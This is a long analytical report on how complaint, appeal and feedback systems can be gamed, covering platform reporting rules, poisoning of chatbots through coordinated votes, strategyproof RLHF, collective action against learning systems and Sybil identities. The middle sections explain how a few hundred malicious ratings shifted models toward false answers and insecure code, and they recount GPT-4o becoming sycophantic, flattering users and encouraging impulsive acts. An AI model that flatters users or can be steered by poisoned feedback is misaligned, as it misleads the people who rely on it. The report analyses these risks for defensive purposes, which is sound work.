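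Article 23 requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, and then to stop processing that person's submissions for a reasonable period. Platforms must judge each case individually, considering at least the number of unfounded submissions, their share of the total, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, the person's intention. They must also explain their policy with examples and publish how many suspensions they impose.

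Suspending people for repeatedly filing rejected notices works much better against one person who files many bad notices than against a campaign that spreads them across many people. Suppose a volunteer reports 300 illegal posts in a year and reviewers wrongly reject a fifth of her notices, giving her 60 rejections. In the same year, 300 attackers each send one false notice about the same journalist and get one rejection each. A platform that suspended anyone with 50 rejections would suspend the volunteer and none of the attackers.

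Article 23 gives the volunteer some protection, because four fifths of her notices succeed and a rejected notice isn't necessarily a manifestly unfounded one. But she is still at risk if she reports something reviewers don't understand, such as coded insults in a language few of them speak, because a correct notice may look absurd to them. Before suspending a frequent reporter, a platform should have somebody who knows the subject check a sample of her rejected notices. It could also move her notices down the queue instead of ignoring them, and keep reading any that concern a threat to someone's life.

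The duty to suspend abusive reporters also seems not to cover reports that only accuse someone of breaking the platform's own rules, because Article 16 notices concern illegal content. Many false reports make only that accusation, including those the Russian network filed. People who are falsely reported are better protected, at least inside the EU. Article 17 entitles them to specific reasons for a suspension, and Article 20 gives them at least six months to complain free of charge, with qualified staff supervising the decision.

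Those complaints can also count against her under Article 23 if the platform considers them manifestly unfounded. Someone facing a reporting campaign may have to complain about ten removals in a week, and a platform that has wrongly accepted the reports may well think her complaints are baseless. The platform should not suspend her right to complain until a person has reviewed the original removals.

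## Coordinated feedback to AI systems that learn from challenges

A false report can silence one person. If the platform also trains its moderation model on that report, the model may start removing similar posts by other people.

Appeals can have the same wider effect. When Ruth sends in proof that she has repaid her old loan, the lender corrects her file. If it also adds her case to the data that trains its scoring model, her appeal slightly changes other people's scores. This is harmless because her corrected record is accurate. But suppose thirty applicants move their debts to relatives, as Keith did, and persuade reviewers to approve them. If the lender treats those appeals as examples of wrongful refusals, the model may start approving other people who have just paid off a loan with borrowed cash, including many who never appealed.

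A lender eventually finds out who repaid, but the company behind a chatbot often has no comparable record. It learns from feedback much more casual than a formal challenge, such as a thumbs-down. A rating matters mainly because it may change later versions of the model, which everyone uses. It doesn't improve the answer the user has just received, so an honest user gains very little from giving one, while someone who wants to change what the chatbot tells other people has a reason to rate hundreds of answers.

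### From a vote to a new model

Companies usually turn feedback into new behaviour in three steps. First, they collect preference data, which records which answers people liked or which of two answers they preferred. They then use this data to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like an answer. Finally, they train the chatbot further, or fine-tune it, so that it more often gives answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

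A common type of reward model gives each answer a score, r, and predicts the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B:

share preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 100 honest users split evenly between answers A and B, both answers get the same score. If 50 more people then agree to vote for A, it has 100 of the 150 votes, or 67%, and the formula scores it about 0.69 higher than B. Fine-tuning can magnify that lead, because the chatbot gets the most reward by giving answer A every time rather than 67% of the time.

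*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used feedback to improve the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions of a model. Most of the reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of answers, because users' reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta tried five reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a love emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It ended up using only continued conversations and thumbs-ups to help select training examples. Neither is a complaint, so users who explained what was wrong with an answer had no direct influence on that selection.

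### What 200 votes can change

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could change a shared model using only prompts and votes. They mixed ordinary feedback from a public dataset with simulated votes from an attacker who rewarded false or harmful answers. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 ratings were malicious. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and learned directly from the votes without a separate reward model.

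In one test, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a test of general ability hardly changed, so a company that checked only such scores would probably miss the attack.

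Adding ordinary votes did little to reduce the effect of the malicious ones. With 100 malicious votes and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary votes are about other things and don't cancel them out. If they are right, a company can't rely on having many users to protect it, though the experiment was much smaller in scale than a large commercial chatbot.

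The attack worked much less well on open questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. When the researchers asked about the animal or the news, the models went back to their original answers, even after training on 5,000 ratings, 40% of them malicious. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, the false answer appeared 16% of the time. Code was more vulnerable. After the standard 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the programs the model wrote switched off a basic security check. Votes seem better at making an existing behavior more common than at adding a new fact.

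Another training method produced weaker effects, about 11% on the choice between two statements and 5% on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main results, which seems to overstate the similarity. They also couldn't test the safeguards that commercial companies may use, so the experiment shows a weakness in the method but doesn't show that anyone could exploit it in ChatGPT.

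*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours online because exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets.

### Sincere votes and the GPT-4o update

Feedback can make a model worse even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

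Most of the votes were probably sincere. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, and people often like being agreed with, so approval is only a proxy for quality. The training raised approval without raising quality. Gaming has the same result, but in this case no user intended it.

OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on the same proxy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and it did well on the standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

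This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the other changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people later regret, but it would do less against an organised group, which could keep voting for months.

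### Removing the reason to lie

A company could combine ratings so that raters gain nothing by lying, instead of trying to identify dishonest raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she prefers by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for learning from raters with different preferences aren't strategyproof.

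In one example, two raters judge a chatbot's answers. Ana cares only about how detailed the answers are, and Ben only about how friendly they are. Style A scores 0.5 on both, while style B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for friendliness. If both raters are honest, their ratings add up to 1 for style A and 0.75 for style B, so the company chooses A.

Now suppose Ana pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail. Style A then appears to be worth nothing to her, so the totals are 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The company switches to B. Ana gains 0.25 by lying, and Ben loses 0.5.

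A strategyproof method would prevent this, but total satisfaction can be much lower. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction in the worst case. Their proof relies on a classic theorem that, with at least three options, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between the same two options.

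Suppose there are ten raters and the rule always follows the first rater's preference. She values option A at 1 and option B at almost 1, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule chooses A, for a total value of 1, although B would have given almost 10. Most real disagreements would be less extreme, but collecting more ratings can't remove the problem.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that leaves raters with only a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. The upper limit on what a rater can gain by lying roughly halves when she rates four times as many answers. But the ratings must cover the full range of behaviour the model might adopt, and the company must be able to adjust each feature independently. That may not be possible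 for a chatbot, since more detailed answers also tend to be longer.

### How a small group can steer a model

Coordination can also give influence to people who have none individually. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) reverses the roles in strategic classification, so that a group of people predicts how a firm will learn from their data.

Suppose a platform for freelancers uses a model to label people's skills. Members of a group add the same unusual but harmless formatting mark to their résumés and pair it with the label "Python developer". They succeed if the trained model then gives that label to any résumé with the mark. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a simple version of the guarantee:

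success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

Here α (alpha) is the group's share of the population and ξ (xi) is how often the mark appears in ordinary résumés. If 1% of freelancers take part and the mark appears in one in 10,000 ordinary résumés, the group succeeds at least 99% of the time. The guaranteed success rate falls to 90% if the mark appears in one in 1,000, and to 1% if it appears in one in 100. A rare mark works better because nearly everything the model learns about it comes from the group.

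The formula assumes that the firm learns perfectly from its data and that members can change their labels as well as their résumés. Hardt and colleagues also ran experiments on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. Fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success. When members couldn't change their labels, they needed a few hundred.

Good Python developers whom the platform has overlooked could use this method to get noticed, but so could people who can't program, and anyone who copies the mark benefits. A group can also try to make a model ignore information. Older engineers like Maria, whom an employer screened out because of her graduation year, might try to make a hiring model ignore graduation years. Borrowers might do the same with missed payments. Hardt and colleagues say their approach is not adversarial, because members are pursuing legitimate interests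 that differ from the firm's. That may be true of many groups, but the mathematics applies equally to groups with no legitimate claim.

*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how members of a group can pool their data to estimate their chances of success before they take any risk. The estimates improve as more members join, so a group's size matters as well as its share of the population. Larger platforms may therefore be more vulnerable, since 1% of their users is a bigger group.

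Groups can also reduce each other's influence. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when a second group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees to several groups that know only part of each other's plans, and presents collective action as a complement to regulation. It would be a poor substitute for regulation, because an excluded group with a strong case could still lose its influence when another group organises.

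### Limiting each person's influence

A company can limit how many votes it counts from each person. With a limit of five, the attacker who cast 200 votes in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues would need 40 accounts, so the limit works only if the company can tell when one person is using several accounts. The limit doesn't affect users who seldom vote. But like a rule that suspends frequent reporters, it can exclude much of the feedback from an honest volunteer who does most of the correcting in a minority language.

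The company can also train the model with differential privacy, which caps the effect of each example and adds random noise. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested this on résumés, images and bank marketing data. Stronger privacy meant a group needed more members to succeed, but it also made the models less accurate. A company could not rely on it to stop a group from having significant influence without making its own model uncompetitive.

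This protection works equally against cheats and people with justified complaints. Solanki and colleagues cite research in which differential privacy reduced accuracy for minority groups. Those groups could therefore get worse decisions and have less power to correct them. Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence that firms use privacy as an excuse to weaken collective action, but they warn that firms could.

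### Medians and strong minority needs

Suppose seven people rate an answer 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 out of 10. The mean and the median are both 5. If two manipulators each add a 10, the mean rises to 6.1 but the median stays at 5. It would take eight manipulators, more than the number of honest raters, to raise the median to 10.

But ratings from a minority with a serious problem also look like a few extreme votes. Suppose a chatbot can give short walking directions or longer ones that mention steps on the route. Ninety people slightly prefer the short version, but ten wheelchair users can't use it. The table shows each group's ratings out of 10.

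| | 90 other users | 10 wheelchair users | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short directions | 7 | 0 | 6.3 | 7 |
| Directions that mention steps | 6 | 10 | 6.4 | 6 |

The mean favours the directions that mention steps, while the median favours the short ones, and adding more users in the same proportions wouldn't change this. Kleine Buening and colleagues promise good results from their median method in large groups, but their result depends on the median being close to the mean. That assumption is reasonable when preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not when a few people need something that the rest barely notice.

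Ten manipulators could cast the same votes as the ten wheelchair users, so no formula that uses only the scores can protect the wheelchair users and stop the manipulators. Viewpoint-balanced rating doesn't solve this if the minority is too small to count as a separate group.

A chatbot company can often avoid the conflict between openness to challenge and resistance to gaming by letting users choose how their own chatbots behave. OpenAI promised more personalisation after the GPT-4o update. If a person's votes affect only her own chatbot, she can't use them to manipulate anyone else's. A lender can't let applicants choose, because they would pick whichever scoring rule approved them.

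### Delay and review before training

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, needs about five hours to train a new version of its model on users' interactions and test it before release. At that speed, a company could release about nine versions in the two days it took OpenAI to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. Frequent updates let a company correct mistakes sooner but leave it little time to notice a campaign of coordinated feedback.

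A company could instead hold new feedback for a few weeks and look for bursts of votes about one subject. It could also train one model with a suspicious batch and another without it, then compare their answers on that subject. Testers need to look for problems that the usual scores miss, as OpenAI learned. It now says it will block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if users in its trials like the model.

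A company can wait to train its model on a complaint and still help the person who complained right away. The lender can correct Ruth's file today and decide in three months whether to train its model on her case. Chatbot users who want a better model have to wait until it is retrained. Small groups may wait longest if reviewers start with the most common complaints, so reviewers should also examine a random sample of the rare ones.

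### Checking corrections against evidence

With independent evidence, one correct complaint can outweigh a thousand false votes. Ruth's bank can confirm that she repaid her loan, and a security test can show that a program is unsafe no matter how many people liked it. Such evidence protects minorities better than a cap or a median does, if they can get it.

Checking every correction by hand would be expensive, but a company that gives the job to another language model may end up rejecting good corrections. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise answers with and without users' feedback, using real conversations and artificial cases with known right answers. Models fixed significantly more problems with the feedback. But when a model could fix a problem only because of the feedback, language models acting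 as judges often failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred a worse one.

A company that used such judges as a filter would throw away many of the corrections it needs most, because those corrections concern things its models don't know. People whose language or circumstances rarely appear in the training data would probably lose the most. The company should check facts against outside records where it can, and have people review a sample of the corrections that its software rejects.

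Some valid complaints, such as that an answer was condescending, can't be checked against a record, so somebody has to judge them. Relying on trained annotators instead of a public button makes it harder to flood the system with false votes, but a small team may share the majority's blind spots. The company could pay people from the affected group to examine the answers, for example by having wheelchair users try out the directions. It could use public votes to choose which answers to examine, and train the model only on what those reviewers find.

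## Limits per person and the problem of false identities

Many defences against misuse set a limit for each person. A lender caps each applicant's test queries, an ombudsman gives each representative ten free cases, a platform weighs each reporter's record, and a chatbot company counts only a few votes from each user. All of these fail if one person can pass as several people. The table shows what someone gains from 100 false identities, which are accounts or names that one party controls but that the system counts as separate people.

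| Limit | One identity | 100 identities |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries per applicant | 50 | 5,000 |
| Free cases per representative | 10 | 1,000 |
| Votes counted per user | 5 | 500 |
| Weight of a reporter with no record | 0.5 | 50 |

Charging for each identity works only if the charge exceeds what the extra identity is worth. Beyond the free allowance, the British financial ombudsman keeps £250 for each case a representative loses. A firm with ten hopeless cases could save £2,500 by filing them under a second name with its own free allowance, so a £100 registration fee wouldn't stop it. For someone probing a system to work out a rule, the value of an extra identity depends on how many they already have. If they need 70 queries and each identity allows 50, a second identity helps a great deal and a third adds nothing.

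### Douceur's argument

Computer scientists call the use of false identities a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers how a computer on a network can tell whether two unfamiliar names belong to different parties. Without a trusted authority, the computer can test the names itself or rely on names it has already accepted to vouch for new ones.

A test might require the person behind each name to solve a puzzle that takes most of a small computer's power. Someone with ten times that power can solve ten puzzles at once and pass as ten people. The tester must also test all the names at the same moment. Otherwise an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another, with no limit on the number of names. An appeals office hears from people throughout the year, so it can't test them all at once. Puzzles designed for humans have stopped working too. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli,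 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge in a common type of CAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs.

Vouching fails for a different reason. If any three accepted members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three false names accepted can use them to admit thousands more.

Douceur concludes that without a central authority, false identities are always possible except under unrealistic conditions, such as everyone having nearly the same computing power. An authority, such as a state that issues identity documents, could still prevent them, and false identities need not be cheap. But an authority may also fail. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, this takes a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel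 stolen identities.

### Phone numbers and payment cards

The most common check is a code sent by text message. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of the cost of getting fake accounts through this check on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers face photo ID rules. At the American price, the mobile phone check that the CFPB announced for its complaints portal would add about $0.26 to the cost of a false complainant. Cheap verifications don't always work, though. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another.

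Prices are low partly because one SIM card can serve many accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, give a simple model of this. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account costs a further c, then

cost per account = K/m + c

when the attacker uses every number fully. Suppose a number costs $2 and supports five accounts, and other costs come to 10 cents per account. A hundred accounts cost $50, although a platform that assumed one number per account would expect $210. Using published prices, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates based on that assumption overstate an attacker's costs by 1.6 to 4.3 times.

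Raising the price of phone numbers can hurt honest people most. If the price rises from $2 to $4, someone with one account pays $2 more, while an attacker who puts five accounts on each number pays only 40 cents more per account. Limiting how many accounts can share a number is better because it costs a person with one account nothing. A strict limit would still shut out families who share a phone, and any phone check shuts out people who don't have one.

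Payment cards are harder to collect in bulk because a bank has normally checked who the holder is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, makes this point about cards and phone numbers, but the Cambridge prices suggest that phone numbers are easier to collect than the framework implies. A card check excludes people without bank accounts, who may have good reason to challenge a refused loan or benefit. It also doesn't stop one person from using several cards.

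### Government identity

A lender usually has its applicants' legal names and credit files, so it can count appeals per person without collecting more information. Counting is harder for a platform or public body whose users may have good reasons to hide their names.

A 2025 Australian government bill would have ended anonymous requests for official documents by making people give their full name and the name of anyone they represented. According to Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, the officials' main argument was that agencies can have a person declared vexatious but can't prove that a series of anonymous requests came from the same person. The online safety regulator, eSafety, had received almost 24 times as many requests as the year before, and said many of them belonged to an "end eSafety" campaign meant to divert its resources.

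The bill might not have stopped that campaign, because thousands of people may be willing to sign such requests with their real names. Requiring a name also achieves little unless somebody checks it. Officials had also warned about AI bots, but according to The Nightly's *AFP finds no evidence of AI bots exploiting FOI system*, the federal police found no sign of them. The government withdrew the bill after strong opposition. In Law Society Journal's *Government backs down on FOI law reforms*, a human rights lawyer explains that whistleblowers use such requests to learn more about wrongdoing before they disclose it, and that anonymity can be crucial to their safety. A public service union had suggested stricter identity requirements for requests involving personal information. That seems a sensible limit, because an agency must not give someone's file to a violent former partner.

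A person may soon be able to prove that she is real without giving her name. EU member states must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026. Porcelli proposes that an approved issuer check the wallet and give each person a fixed number of digital tokens. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognise them later. When the person spends one on a website, the site learns only that some real person vouches for the visitor. If the site accepts three issuers and each gives a person ten tokens per period, she can appear as at most 30 visitors in that period.

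This limit doesn't work yet because today's wallets let people create several pseudonyms for the same issuer, and each pseudonym can collect a new set of tokens. To protect privacy, the tokens also prevent a site from recognising returning visitors. The site can still enforce a query budget, but it can't build up a reporter's record or bar someone who has abused the system. A separate, lasting pseudonym for each site would solve this, but the wallets don't support what Porcelli's version needs.

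The scheme would also exclude anyone without a wallet, including people who live outside the EU or have no suitable device. And a state could stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking her identity data, which matters if she is challenging a decision by that state.

### Proof of personhood

Some private systems try to prove that an account belongs to a unique human without relying on a government. The largest, World, scans people's irises with a device called an Orb. By its own count, it has verified about 18 million people, or roughly one in 450 worldwide. It raised $52 million in July 2026 to expand its use on services such as Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October it launched tools for banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). People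 in more than 150 countries can download its app, but they still have to visit an Orb to get the full proof (EconoTimes, 2026, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). A lender that required this proof today would turn away nearly all its applicants, and some would never agree to an eye scan.

Someone else can still gain control of a credential that belongs to one person. Idena, an earlier system, made everyone take a test at the same time, which is close to what Douceur's argument requires. Organisers then paid people for access to their accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore treats limits based on such credentials as reliable only if people can't resell or share the credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

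Even so, renting real people costs more than buying phone verifications. Porcelli cites a marketplace where AI agents hire humans for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. At that price, 100 borrowed identities would cost $2,500, compared with $26 for 100 phone verifications. The higher price would put off most people who want to vote down a chatbot's answers. But the scammer who used 30 SIM cards to take $30,000 from a lender in a day would have paid $750 for 30 borrowed identities, which would not have deterred him.

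### Patterns across accounts

An organisation can also let people register freely and look for accounts that act together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model, Claude. These accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 each, which would not be unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic says it connected them through synchronised timing, shared payment methods and technical data. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

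This is the company's own account of its rivals, but it shows that detection works better against large campaigns, which leave traces, than against a prober who needs only three accounts and leaves very few. Detection also comes late, because an organisation has already answered many of the queries by the time it notices a pattern.

Software that detects false identities doesn't burden honest people unless it flags them by mistake. Suppose 100,000 honest people and 1,000 false identities file challenges, and the software flags 90% of the false identities and 1% of the honest people. It flags 900 false identities and 1,000 honest people, so more than half of those flagged are honest. They may have been flagged because they copied the same advice from a charity or used the same library computer. Schmitz and colleagues report that Japanese authorities once responded to a flood of public comments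 by blocking internet addresses. Blocking an address can shut out everyone who shares it. An organisation should therefore ask flagged people for more proof before it rejects their challenges.

### One challenge for each decision

The cheapest control is often to accept a challenge only if it concerns an actual decision. The lender can print a single-use code on each refusal letter and require that code for an appeal. Someone with 100 email addresses and one refusal can then file only one appeal. Ruth already has the letter, so she doesn't need a passport, a smartphone or an eye scan to appeal. The same code can unlock her 50 test queries.

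A cheat who wants a second appeal must apply again and be refused again. Applying for a second loan requires another name with a credit history, but applying for a second job may require only an email address and an invented CV. The limit therefore works only as well as the checks on applications, and an employer that accepts applications from anyone may have to confirm that an applicant exists before letting her test the system.

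The rule requiring a refusal letter doesn't suit reports about other people, because someone who sees a threat or a scam has no such letter. A platform that demanded one would receive almost no reports. It could still use the rule for appeals, so that only the owner of a suspended account can challenge the suspension.

The rule also does little to limit organisations that receive many decisions. A large medical group can bring thousands of payment disputes because insurers make thousands of payments to it. The office then has to charge repeat filers or handle similar disputes together.

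An organiser could also get around a per-person limit by paying 100 people to apply for loans and hand over their codes. Sellers already trade in verified identities. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a wholesale site that offers TikTok accounts, some labelled as having passed China's real-name check. A lender could catch some of this by checking whether many borrowers send their appeals from the same device or ask for the money to be paid into the same bank account.

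Some people may never receive a letter, like those whom the Dutch system SyRI flagged. Anyone who suspects that a hidden decision affected them should be able to ask whether one exists, and the office should give them a code if it does.

### AI agents that file for real people

If 10,000 people each use an AI agent to file three well-founded challenges, the office receives 30,000 filings, and even a perfect identity check would remove none of them.

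Much of the current growth seems to be of this kind. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the British newspaper's report, quotes a senior Labour Party caseworker saying that people had used AI in some way to write half the emails her office received. In New Zealand, government agencies completed over 87,000 information requests in the last financial year, and the Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) reports a significant increase in the number of people using AI to make them. The chief ombudsman said this was putting pressure on the whole system, but he saw benefits for people who need help expressing a complaint. Beckett is building an agent to request documents from the European Commission, and an identity check would confirm only that he is entitled to them.

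Offices should count the people behind the agents and give each person one allowance, however many agents that person runs. An agent that works for twenty clients should therefore get twenty allowances. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that proof of personhood doesn't carry over to agents, since anyone can easily copy one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* instead proposes tying each agent to a human in a way that others can check. An office could then ask an agent to prove that a particular client had authorised a particular challenge.

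This wouldn't protect a secret decision rule. A company with 100 genuine clients has 5,000 lawful test queries, as many as a cheat with 100 false identities. It can combine the results and use them to advise its next client. The lender could forbid this, but that would also forbid the kind of pooling that helped German volunteers find problems in SCHUFA's credit scores. It is safer for the lender to assume that a large adviser will learn the rule, and to check the facts that applicants submit.

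Reliable digital identity still helps an office cope with real claimants. Schmitz and colleagues recommend it partly because it lets an office fill in data it already holds, which saves work for both sides, and automatically limit filings per claimant. Such a limit restrains one person who files every day but has no effect when 10,000 people each file once.

The Netherlands tried to reduce filings by targeting intermediaries. After a surge in objections to property tax valuations, a reform stopped firms from collecting fees on certain requests. This removes a firm's reason to recruit clients, including those whose homes the council has overvalued. But a homeowner who can get a free chatbot to write her objection doesn't need the firm, so the council may receive her objection anyway. It will then need enough staff to answer such objections, or more accurate valuations to prevent them.

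## Ombudsmen, auditors and advocates who see what the public cannot

Suppose the lender's fraud filter blocks any application from a device that has recently sent several others. Ruth applied from a library computer, so the filter blocks her. If the lender told her why, she could quickly clear this up, but a fraudster given the same explanation would buy a second phone. Limits on queries don't help, because a single honest answer reveals what triggers the block.

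The lender could instead hide the trigger from Ruth and show it to a trusted intermediary, a third party who must act for her or for the public. Ruth gives up examining the decision herself, and someone who knows the rule examines it instead. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the intermediary sees, what he is allowed to tell her, and whether anyone has to act on his findings.

### Four kinds of intermediary

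| | Sees | May tell the decision subject | Can order a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | The organisation's file on her case | Findings and reasons, without protected details | Sometimes |
| Auditor | The system and its results for many people | Usually only a general report | No |
| Licensed representative | The system, on behalf of one client | A summary she can use in a challenge | No |
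| Security-cleared advocate | The secret evidence in one case | Almost nothing without permission | No, but a judge can |

Ombudsmen differ most in their power to impose a remedy. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can bind a firm if the consumer accepts its decision, but the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy. Data protection authorities in the EU do similar work with stronger powers. They can demand any information they need from a company and order it to comply with the law, and their staff must keep the information confidential.

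An auditor might discover that the filter wrongly blocks hundreds of library users, but he wouldn't normally reopen Ruth's case, and he may not be able to make the lender change the filter. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cannot force agencies to adopt its recommendations. It made 24 recommendations to seven agencies in March 2025, according to its *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025).

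### Stewart's plan for fraud and security systems

Under Stewart's proposal, most applicants would get 50 test queries, but people whom a system has flagged for fraud, abuse or a security threat would not. Stewart reasons that people who test a hiring system mostly want fair treatment, while the adversaries of a fraud detector want to evade it. Intermediaries would therefore do the testing in flagged cases.

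For fraud detection, licensed representatives would examine the system's internals after a delay and give their clients a summary of what they found. They would owe a duty of confidence like a lawyer's and face professional sanctions for misusing what they saw. For abuse detection, a regulator would run tests and publish error rates. For national security, a neutral third party would hold the results and check how the system had behaved, and a judge would review them in private.

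A representative could help Ruth without telling her what triggered the block. He would see that the filter had flagged her device, find out that the device belonged to a library, and ask the lender to lift the block. This works because he can check the innocent explanation without asking her. If she had borrowed a neighbour's phone, he would have to ask her about it, and the question would reveal the trigger.

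Published error rates would help Ruth less. If the filter were wrong about 30% of people in her age group, she would have a reason to ask for another look, but no evidence about her own case.

Stewart expects delays and representatives' fees to outweigh the value of the extra knowledge to adversaries, but gives no figures. The scammer who took $30,000 from a lender in one day could have afforded a representative. A representative paid a share of the winnings, like those who file complaints in bulk, would also be tempted to use what he learned from one client's case to coach the next. Licensing representatives therefore matters more than the fees they charge, but Stewart leaves the design of the licensing body to others.

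### What 168 lawsuits show about access to evidence

Stewart's argument for access draws on 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. Access could mean seeing anything from the system's logic to its outputs. Success included a judgment, an official finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
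| Some access to evidence | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| No access | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

The gap is very large, but the 9% comes from only 11 cases. (Elsewhere the paper counts 13 resolved cases without access, which makes the rate 8%.) Another 17 cases without access were still open, more than had been resolved. If all 17 succeeded and all 31 open cases with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That outcome is very unlikely, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the unresolved cases.

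Selection is a bigger problem. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case is more likely both to persuade a judge to order disclosure and to win. Stewart accepts this and doesn't claim that access caused the successes. One researcher coded all the cases, and recoding 50 of them two weeks later gave the same answer on access for 47. That shows consistency, but a second person might have classified some cases differently. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so a case could count as having access partly because it was well developed. At least three of the ten failures without access were claims by ride-hailing drivers that courts sent to arbitration, and better evidence about the algorithm might not have kept those claims in court.

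The study is more useful for showing who gets access. Government agencies had it in all 34 of their resolved cases, while people with private lawyers or no lawyer lacked it in 9 of 32. Four plaintiffs received detailed explanations but no access to evidence, and all four lost. Six plaintiffs had full access to platforms' algorithms and still lost, because a US law, Section 230, shields platforms from many claims over what their users post.

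### Reasons for people on the No Fly List

The US government's No Fly List bars people from flying on American airlines or through American airspace. It is part of a terrorist watchlist that contained over a million names in 2024. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs with other agencies, decides who goes on both lists and needs only reasonable suspicion to add someone. Giving people the full reasons for their listing could reveal an informant or show a real plotter how much the government knows.

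Before 2015, people who complained got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. A federal court held in 2014 that this violated their right to due process, and the government changed the procedure. *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes the new steps. The traveller first gets a letter stating whether he is on the list. If he asks for more, a second letter names the criterion he met and may summarise the unclassified evidence. He can reply with his own evidence. The Center then recommends whether to keep him on the list, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) decides. The traveller can then take the case to an appeals court.

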